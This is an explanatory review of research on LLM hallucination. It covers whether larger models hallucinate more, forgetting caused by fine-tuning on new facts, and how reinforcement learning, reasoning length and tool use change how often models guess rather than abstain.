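Questions about things that don't exist test only whether a model abstains, since any informative answer must be false. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included such questions in a test where models had to answer from supplied documents. Under the most favourable settings, Meta's Llama 3.1 made up an answer 40% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Llama's rate did not rise or fall steadily with size, and two models from another family, GLM,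 stayed below 4%.

Other comparisons gave similarly mixed results. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that hallucination generally fell with size among three small Qwen2.5 models, though not steadily. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), the share of false outputs from three Phi-3 models, with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, fluctuated rather than falling with size. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), the smallest model tested did worst, with errors in up to 60% of its Icelandic answers, but a 14-billion-parameter model did better than two much larger ones in German.

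Whether larger models hallucinate more seems to depend heavily on the type of question. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on impossible programming requests. Some requests were mathematically impossible, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. Others named software packages that didn't exist.

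| Type of request | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% hallucinated | 32% hallucinated |
| Non-existent software or features | 88% hallucinated | 61% hallucinated |

The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, wrote code for all 22 of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages. A model can learn general rules about what is impossible and apply them to new requests, but it can't use a rule to tell whether someone has published a package under a plausible name. The rates come from different model families, so newer training methods may account for part of the improvement. Within OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters had the same overall rate.

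A similar difference appears in *KGHaluBench*, which asks models to describe people, places and other subjects. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to identify the subject 55% of the time, compared with 12% for larger commercial models. The commercial models had a much smaller advantage on details, and about 40% of their replies contained one false fact. They also differ from the smaller models in many ways besides size.

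Short-answer tests might miss a different problem with larger models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that larger models start a reply with a smaller gap in knowledge, but their errors build up faster as the reply goes on. After a model makes something up, its measured uncertainty drops back almost at once, while the risk of another fabrication stays raised for much longer. The paper measures errors partly by how far a model's probabilities differ from those of a stronger model, which can also be wrong. Larger models also don't necessarily make more false statements overall, since they start with a smaller gap. The result is still a reason not to judge long replies by short-answer tests.

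### Whether small models know their limits better

OpenAI disputes the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinating, giving the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can therefore easily say so. Kalai and colleagues add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. An experiment by Zucchet and colleagues fits part of this argument. Their models showed no false confidence about unfamiliar people before they had learned about anyone, but developed it once they had learned about some people. However, the experiment tracked changes during training and did not compare small models with large ones.

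Jung and Gonen (2026) provide some direct evidence in *PhantomBench* that larger models hallucinate more. They combined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and removed any that appeared in a very large collection of text. They then asked models what the terms and names meant, or when and where they originated. Larger models were often more likely than smaller ones to answer rather than abstain.

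A low rate on this test can reflect general caution instead of self-knowledge. Jung and Gonen found that models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones. Dasu and colleagues' results count against any general advantage for small models. Their smallest models were the most likely to write code for impossible requests, even though saying that a package doesn't exist takes little computing power. The evidence is compatible with OpenAI's claim that a small model can know its limits more easily than a large one, but many small models fail to recognize theirs.

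A model's size partly determines how much it knows. A larger model can store more facts from its training data, provided they appear there often enough, so there are fewer questions on which it might guess. Size explains much less about what a model does when it lacks the answer. On *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave false information in 7% of cases, Mistral with 7 billion in 34%, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion in 73%. Differences that large between models of similar size must come mainly from something else, such as their data or training.

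## Experiments in which learning new material displaces old facts

Training could cause hallucination by destroying knowledge that a model already had. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is the process behind Perez-Beltrachini's remark in the Times. It can happen because a neural network uses the same parameters, or weights, for many purposes, and training on something new changes those weights regardless of what else depends on them.

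### Forgetting with one weight

Suppose that a model has only one weight, w. Task 1 needs w to be 1, and task 2 needs it to be −1. The loss on each task is the squared distance from the value that the task needs:

task 1 loss = (w − 1)²

task 2 loss = (w + 1)²

The model learns task 1 first, so w is 1 and the task 1 loss is 0. Each step of training on task 2 then multiplies the slope of the task 2 loss, 2(w + 1), by a step size of 0.25 and subtracts the result from w. The first slope is 4, so w moves from 1 to 0. The next slope is 2, so w moves to −0.5.

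| Steps on task 2 | w | Task 2 loss | Task 1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

More steps would bring w ever closer to −1, where the task 1 loss is 4. The calculation doesn't include the task 1 loss, so training continues however large that loss gets.

Adding a second weight, v, that only task 2 uses removes the conflict. Task 2 now needs w + v to be −1, so w = 1 and v = −2 satisfy both tasks. The more complex model can do both tasks, unlike the simpler one, so complexity alone doesn't explain forgetting.

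Training won't necessarily find those values, though. If it starts from w = 1 and v = 0 and adjusts both weights, one step takes them to 0 and −1. That solves task 2, so training stops with the task 1 loss at 1. If training holds w fixed and adjusts only v, then v moves to −1, then −1.5, and on towards −2, and the model forgets nothing.

### Lost facts and lost caution

The forgetting argument combines two claims, that a model may lose facts and that it may stop abstaining when it lacks a fact. A lost fact leads to a hallucination only if the model gives an answer instead of replying "I don't know".

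Suppose forgetting reduces a model's accuracy from 60% to 50%. If the model abstains whenever it lacks the answer, its error rate is zero both before and after the forgetting. If it instead gives a wrong answer in 80% of those cases, its error rate rises from 32% to 40%.

Testing whether models lose facts requires different experiments from testing whether they lose caution. Most experiments on lost facts train a model to answer every question, so it gives a false answer for nearly every fact it has lost.

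### Fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know

Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out what the model knew, they ran each question through it 170 times, varying the examples that came before the question, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

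The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown facts had become harmful. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula for accuracy on the test questions, in per cent:

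accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and a model that has learned the whole set should score about 36.4%.

The model also lost facts that it had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the most reliably known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

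The damage spread to types of question that weren't in the training set. Learning where unfamiliar places were, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founder of an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in what it knew. If so, some of the facts that seemed lost may still have been in the model.

In a further test, the researchers took the half of the training questions that the model didn't already know and replaced their answers with "I don't know". After 50 passes through the training data, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 38.8% right. The model trained with the replacements answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all test questions, the change reduced wrong answers from about 61% to 21% and right answers from about 39%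 to 34%.

These results all come from tests of one model on short factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the errors came from damaged knowledge or from a new habit of guessing.

### Learning new facts, with a control

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. They kept a third set of well-known facts out of training to test what the model forgot.

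Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them.

Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the training without the unknown facts. Held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss of accuracy, not fine-tuning in general. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below their own controls.

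The small model lost more accuracy on facts it knew less firmly. On questions it had answered correctly only some of the time, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Leaving out new material protects facts that a model knows well, but not necessarily those it can barely recall. On barely recalled facts, accuracy started at about 15% to 17%. Training on known facts alone reduced it to 4% or 5%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at about 14%.

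### Why similar names do more damage

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of the damage. If training had taught the model to answer when it didn't know, any unfamiliar facts should do similar damage. If the model was running out of storage, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they were about. If new facts were overwriting old ones with similar internal representations, the damage should depend on how similar those representations were.

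To separate these causes, they taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, and the identifiers reduced it by no more than 4.

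They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each type of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each type of name.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
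|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which every place has a "key", a list of numbers that represents it. The model scores each country against the key and answers with the highest scorer. When it learns a new fact, the scores for an old place change too:

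change in a country's score = learning rate × answer term × overlap between the two keys

The answer term depends on the countries, and the overlap depends on the two places. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 1 point as the answer for Milan. The model then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2. If the keys for Milan and Bergadena overlap by 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.4, and the model places Milan in Greece unless Italy's score has risen too. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece's score for Milan rises by only 0.2, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

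This account predicts which names do more damage but not how much. It also fits the finding that the type of answer made almost no difference. Realistic place names caused a drop of 38 to 41 points whether Kaplan and colleagues paired them with real countries, invented countries or random labels.

Random identifiers need at least as much storage as realistic names, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the difference in results. The experiment probably didn't fill the model, however. Naming one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so the answers to a million questions take about 8 million bits. At the rate Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model of this size could store about 3 billion bits. A nearly full model might behave differently.

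The evidence against a learned habit of guessing is also good but incomplete. Training with either type of name taught the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, yet only the realistic names did much harm. The model may still have learned to guess about anything that looked like a place name. Measurements inside the network favour interference, since its representations of held-out places drifted by about 11% with realistic names and 5% with identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the interference may block a model's access to some facts without erasing them.

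### Learning without forgetting

In the two-weight example, holding one weight fixed prevented forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tried the same approach on a real model. They updated only its attention layers, which select the earlier text to use, and froze the feed-forward layers, which previous research had linked to storing facts. The model kept its old knowledge but learned only 1% of the new facts. This method would suit a developer who wants to teach a format or style rather than add knowledge.

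Their other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. They trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. For the rest of the training, which included the new facts, they penalized the model whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's.

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
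| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only (control) | none | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced new learning by about one percentage point. It also takes extra computation because the saved copy must also process the training examples. A stronger penalty slowed learning considerably. Applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the copy assigned the highest probability at each position was enough, while a penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect. Limiting how far the weights could move worked much less well than self-distillation, and the best such method that Kaplan and colleagues tried kept 83.4% of held-out facts.

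They also tested the remedies on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, using 15,000 examples in which facts appear only incidentally. Under ordinary fine-tuning, held-out accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation did not appear to harm the model's ability to follow instructions, while attention-only training improved that ability slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

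The effect on this more realistic data was small. Accuracy rose before it fell, so ordinary fine-tuning left the model only 2.6 percentage points below where it started, a difference of about six of the test's 229 questions. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations are "not an inevitable cost of factual learning", and their results support this for the models they tested.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less

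These experiments used fine-tuning, but Perez-Beltrachini was talking about reinforcement learning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods directly in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then gave it six tests of other abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. They ran each method with many settings so they could compare models that did equally well on the new task.

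With reinforcement learning, scores on the other tests hardly changed. With fine-tuning they fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Fine-tuning uses answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, so the model never has to change its behavior much.

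Suppose that a model gives the reply "Paris" 40% of the time, "It is Paris" 10% of the time and wrong replies the other 50%. Reinforcement learning that rewards either correct reply could raise them to 80% and 20%, in the same proportion as before. Fine-tuning on examples that all read "It is Paris" pushes that reply towards 100%. Both models would always be right, but the second has changed much more. A standard measure of the change from old probabilities p to new probabilities q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

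D(q‖p) = sum of q(x) × ln(q(x)/p(x)) over all replies x

The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69, for the first model and ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30, for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning arrives at the fully successful solution that diverges least from the starting model.

In a small network trained on images of digits and clothes, this divergence, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, it explained 71%. With p and q swapped, as in the proof, the divergence explained 93% in the small network.

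But supervised fine-tuning can preserve knowledge at least as well as reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the small network on correct labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched the results of reinforcement learning.

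Other papers report broadly similar results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with fine-tuning, though the result can reverse in a very simple mathematical case where the starting model favours a single type of answer. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that in a linear model, even entirely correct examples can cause forgetting if they also teach a particular style.

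Companies were relying more on the method that causes less forgetting, so forgetting is a weaker explanation for hallucination in reasoning models than Perez-Beltrachini's remark suggests. But the language models in *RL's Razor* were small, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the result holds for the largest ones. Longer training may also increase forgetting. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can make models forget easy problems they used to solve. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), the longer a model trained on one of three benchmarks, the further its scores fell on the other two.

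### Factual recall before and after reasoning training

Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others gets the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question, before and after further training. It counts how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, across nearly 30 combinations of model and training.

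Training a base model to reason caused little forgetting overall and brought large gains in mathematics and logic, but the losses were moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. This gives Perez-Beltrachini's remark some support, since tests of hallucination often ask about such facts. But training a base model to be an ordinary chatbot caused about as much forgetting, so these losses don't explain why a reasoning model would hallucinate more than an ordinary one.

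Some of the apparent losses of knowledge were formatting errors. When Harmon and colleagues read individual replies, they found models that put the answer inside computer code, or gave a number when the test required a letter. Lucky guesses can also look like forgetting, because the tests were multiple-choice. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest. If it takes the test twice with no change in knowledge, 7.5% of all its answers will go from right to wrong by chance (0.4 × 1/4 × 3/4). Harmon and colleagues' correction would subtract only 3%, so the true amount of forgetting may be lower than they report.

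Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they saw no clear difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They compared models that various groups had already released, so they couldn't use the same training questions for both methods.

Larger models usually forgot less in this study. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found the same for safety and helpfulness after further fine-tuning, but *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across most abilities.

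Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured recall most directly, in *Beyond Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact that was in the training set, so the models couldn't raise their scores by memorising new facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of questions before and after training.

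| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Recall improved substantially on three of the four sets but hardly changed on SimpleQA, where the models had recalled very little to begin with. Fine-tuning on the same questions helped much less, and it slightly reduced Llama's accuracy on two of the sets.

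The training seems to have made stored facts easier to reach. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from each model. Among questions a model had originally got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were right, but only 6% to 13% of those where none were. With 256 attempts per question, the models without this training could usually find the facts that the trained models gave on the first attempt.

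*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes that post-training changes how models process questions but leaves their representations of facts intact. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), the same models recalled more facts with written reasoning switched on than with it off. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions improves this.

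These gains show that reinforcement learning need not erase knowledge. But they came from training on factual questions, so they don't show what happens to facts when a company trains a model mainly on mathematics and code. Yang and colleagues also used binary grading as the reward and reported only accuracy, so their results can't show whether the models became more willing to guess at the facts they still couldn't recall.

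## Experiments in which later training makes models guess more

Further training can make a model give more false answers, even if it forgets nothing, by making it less likely to abstain. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect from instruction training in older models. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect, because developers often reward only correct answers. This is also binary grading, but here the score changes the model directly instead of through developers' choices.

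### Training on problems that all have answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Since every problem had an answer, "I don't know" always earned 0.

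The researchers then gave the models unsolvable problems. In one, someone writes a run of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The model has to find the erased number without knowing where the run starts, which the original problem specified. After standard training, a model assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

On 600 unsolvable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before the training and 8% afterwards. All four models abstained less after the training on all three test sets, including one of factual questions. The models were already poor at abstaining before the training.

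### Mixing in 10% unsolvable problems

Shi and colleagues repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unsolvable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares standard training with the 10% mixture.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Correct on school mathematics (GSM8K) | Correct on competition problems (AMC 2023) |
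|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most unsolvable problems. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unsolvable problems before it did the same.

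The reward explains both the improvement and the cost. Suppose that a model gives a problem a probability q of being unsolvable, and has a probability p of getting it right if it is solvable. The expected rewards are

"I don't know": q

an answer: (1 − q) × p

Under standard training q is zero, so abstaining never earns more reward than answering. If 10% of problems are unsolvable and the model can't tell which, q is 0.1, and abstaining earns more whenever p is below 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. With a 50% mixture, abstaining earns more for any p below 100%. The reward can therefore train a model to abstain on hard problems it might have solved, unless the model learns to recognise the unsolvable ones.

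The results fit this calculation. The 10% mixture lowered accuracy more on the competition problems than on school mathematics for three of the four models. With the 50% mixture, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost almost no accuracy.

This is strong evidence about the cause, because only the mixture of problems changed, while the models and the training method stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the models learned when to abstain. All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The accuracy tests covered only mathematics, so we can't tell from them whether the models did this. The training data were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged about 87% of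 them valid.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, later retitled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with six ordinary models from the same families. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat human misconceptions; HaluEval, in which the model judges which of two answers is correct; and HalluQA, a test in Chinese. The reasoning models did worse on all three. The table gives scores for three of the pairs and for two unpaired OpenAI models. Higher scores are better.

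| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng present this as an effect of reinforcement learning, but only two of the six pairs test that directly. The other four reasoning models are "distilled", meaning that developers fine-tuned them on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Two of these show the largest falls in the table. Some of their HaluEval scores are also suspiciously low. Random guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, so missing knowledge alone can't explain a score of 11.6%. The model may often have replied in a form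 that the grader couldn't use.

However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Hu and colleagues regard the question as unsettled because Li and Ng found more hallucination even when fine-tuning came first.

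The conflict is smaller than it seems. Li and Ng's four distilled models were fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, so Yao and colleagues would predict their poor results. DeepSeek-R1 is harder to explain. Its developers used both stages, yet it did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on every test, so using both doesn't guarantee good results. The behavior that training rewards may matter more than the number of stages, since Shi and colleagues raised one model's abstention rate from 1% to 81% by changing a tenth of the problems in a single stage.

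### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to mistakes in R1's reasoning. They also offer a mathematical explanation. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, the random variation in each training update, relative to its average size, is roughly

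√((1 − p)/p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%, so learning is erratic on hard questions. Li and Ng add that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare correct ones, which increases the risk of false statements. If a model is completely certain of a wrong answer, it never produces the right one, so it never receives a reward that could correct it.

The last point explains why an error might survive training, but not why training would create new ones. None of the three points concerns abstention, where Shi and colleagues found the clearest effect.

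Li and Ng's remedy is to check each sentence of the reasoning against a supplied text. A sentence scores 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The model's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. For example, if the reasoning has four sentences, of which the text supports two and contradicts one, and the final answer is correct, the reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25. The method also makes the contradicted sentence less likely in future, even though the final answer was correct.

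Training Qwen2.5-7B in this way raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.2 to 58.4, its HaluEval score from 48.0 to 83.0, and its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 35.7 to 75.5. The model also did better on HaluEval and the mathematics problems than a version rewarded only for final answers. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore doesn't have to increase hallucination. However, the method needs a reliable text to check each factual question against, which Li and Ng had for the 2,000 factual questions in their training set. They also didn't report abstentions separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing more and how much from guessing less.

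### Calls to tools that don't exist

Developers increasingly connect models to tools, which are outside programs for tasks such as checking the weather or searching a database. A model that lacks the right tool can make up both a tool and its output. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test of this from 296 tools in *The Reasoning Trap*. Each request needs one particular tool, but the model has either no tool or only an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should reply that it can't help.

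Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tasks that required tools, and its hallucination rate rose as it got better at them. The rate also rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics, so practice with tools can't be the whole explanation.

To find out whether reasoning was responsible, they trained two versions of the model to use tools, with the same data, reward and settings. One version had to write out its reasoning before it called a tool, and the other called tools directly. They then tried two remedies on the version that reasoned. They instructed it not to use any tool that the prompt didn't provide, and, separately, they used preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one, here the honest one.

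| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an unsuitable tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus the instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

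Hallucination rose much more in the version with the reasoning step. Without reasoning, the score on tool tasks rose by 0.06 and hallucination with no tool rose by 6.6 points. With reasoning, the score rose by 0.23, about four times as much, and hallucination rose by 55.4 points, about eight times as much. Part of the gap in hallucination may exist because the version with reasoning learned more from the training. But hallucination grew by a larger factor than the score did, so reasoning itself seems to have added to the problem.

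Yin and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply become worse at following instructions. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points, far too little to explain the change.

The preference training removed just over 60% of the increase in hallucination, but also about half the gain on tool tasks. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but they tried only two remedies on one model. Shi and colleagues found a much better trade-off between hallucination and performance in mathematics, at least for some models.

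Comparing different models also makes the effect look less inevitable. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, also hallucinated more with reasoning, mostly when it was given an unsuitable tool. In that situation, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tool available, it rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests. But even with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B made up missing tools far less often than the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did before any extra training. Differences in how developers had trained the two models mattered more here than whether the model reasoned.

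### Longer reasoning at answer time

Reasoning can change how often a model abstains even when its weights stay the same. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought before answering factual questions from memory. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

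Accuracy rarely kept improving as models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised the share of all questions answered wrongly by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5 mini, the share rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

Most of the new errors came from answering more questions. At the higher setting, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new hallucinations on SimpleQA were answers to questions it had left unanswered at the lower setting. Very few replaced a correct answer. This supports the argument in Axios that reasoning models "take more swings at the plate", though few of the additional answers were correct.

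Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement by pointing out that more thinking can't supply an arbitrary fact the model doesn't contain, such as a stranger's birthday. Thinking can still help a model find a fact it does contain, and they note that some reasoning may be better than none, but the benefit then levels off.

Longer reasoning may also make a model overconfident. On a question about an award, gpt-oss-20b first suggested "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and ended up "fairly sure". The wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at the low setting and 17.2% at the high setting. Because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at the high setting, the wrong answer still appeared after roughly three times as many tokens. The model then had much more text left in which to justify it.

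Longer reasoning instead reduced errors on SimpleQA for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In about nine out of ten cases where a false answer disappeared, the model had abstained rather than found the right answer. Extra reasoning can therefore make a model either guess more or abstain more. Instructions also affect how often models abstain. Zhao and colleagues had to drop the request to answer only when sure for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, because it made both models abstain on more than 80% of questions.

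### Falsehoods that earn a reward

Training can also reinforce false statements that a model writes while reasoning, because rewarding a correct final answer makes the whole reply more likely. For example, a model might suggest that Mount Everest is in Arizona, reject the idea, and then correctly name Everest as the highest mountain.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, looked for this effect in six open models. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on general-knowledge questions and, separately, on questions about stories and articles the models had already studied. They collected false statements from the reasoning in replies whose final answers were correct. These statements appeared in about 27% to 55% of the sentences, depending on the model and the questions.

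They turned each falsehood into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three plausible alternatives. They then measured how often the model chose the falsehood at several points during training:

memorisation score = average recall after the reward − recall just before it

A model that chose its rewarded falsehoods 40% of the time before the reward and 45% of the time on average afterwards would score 5 percentage points. The average score across all models and both sets of questions was 4.83 points. For falsehoods that the models produced on questions outside the training set, it was only 0.17 points, so training had not made the models more likely to choose falsehoods in general.

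Retracting a falsehood gave no protection, as scores for statements a model had retracted were within 0.18 points of scores for those it had left uncorrected. Models also retained falsehoods from early in training after a second pass through the questions. A penalty of a commonly used strength for moving away from the starting model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

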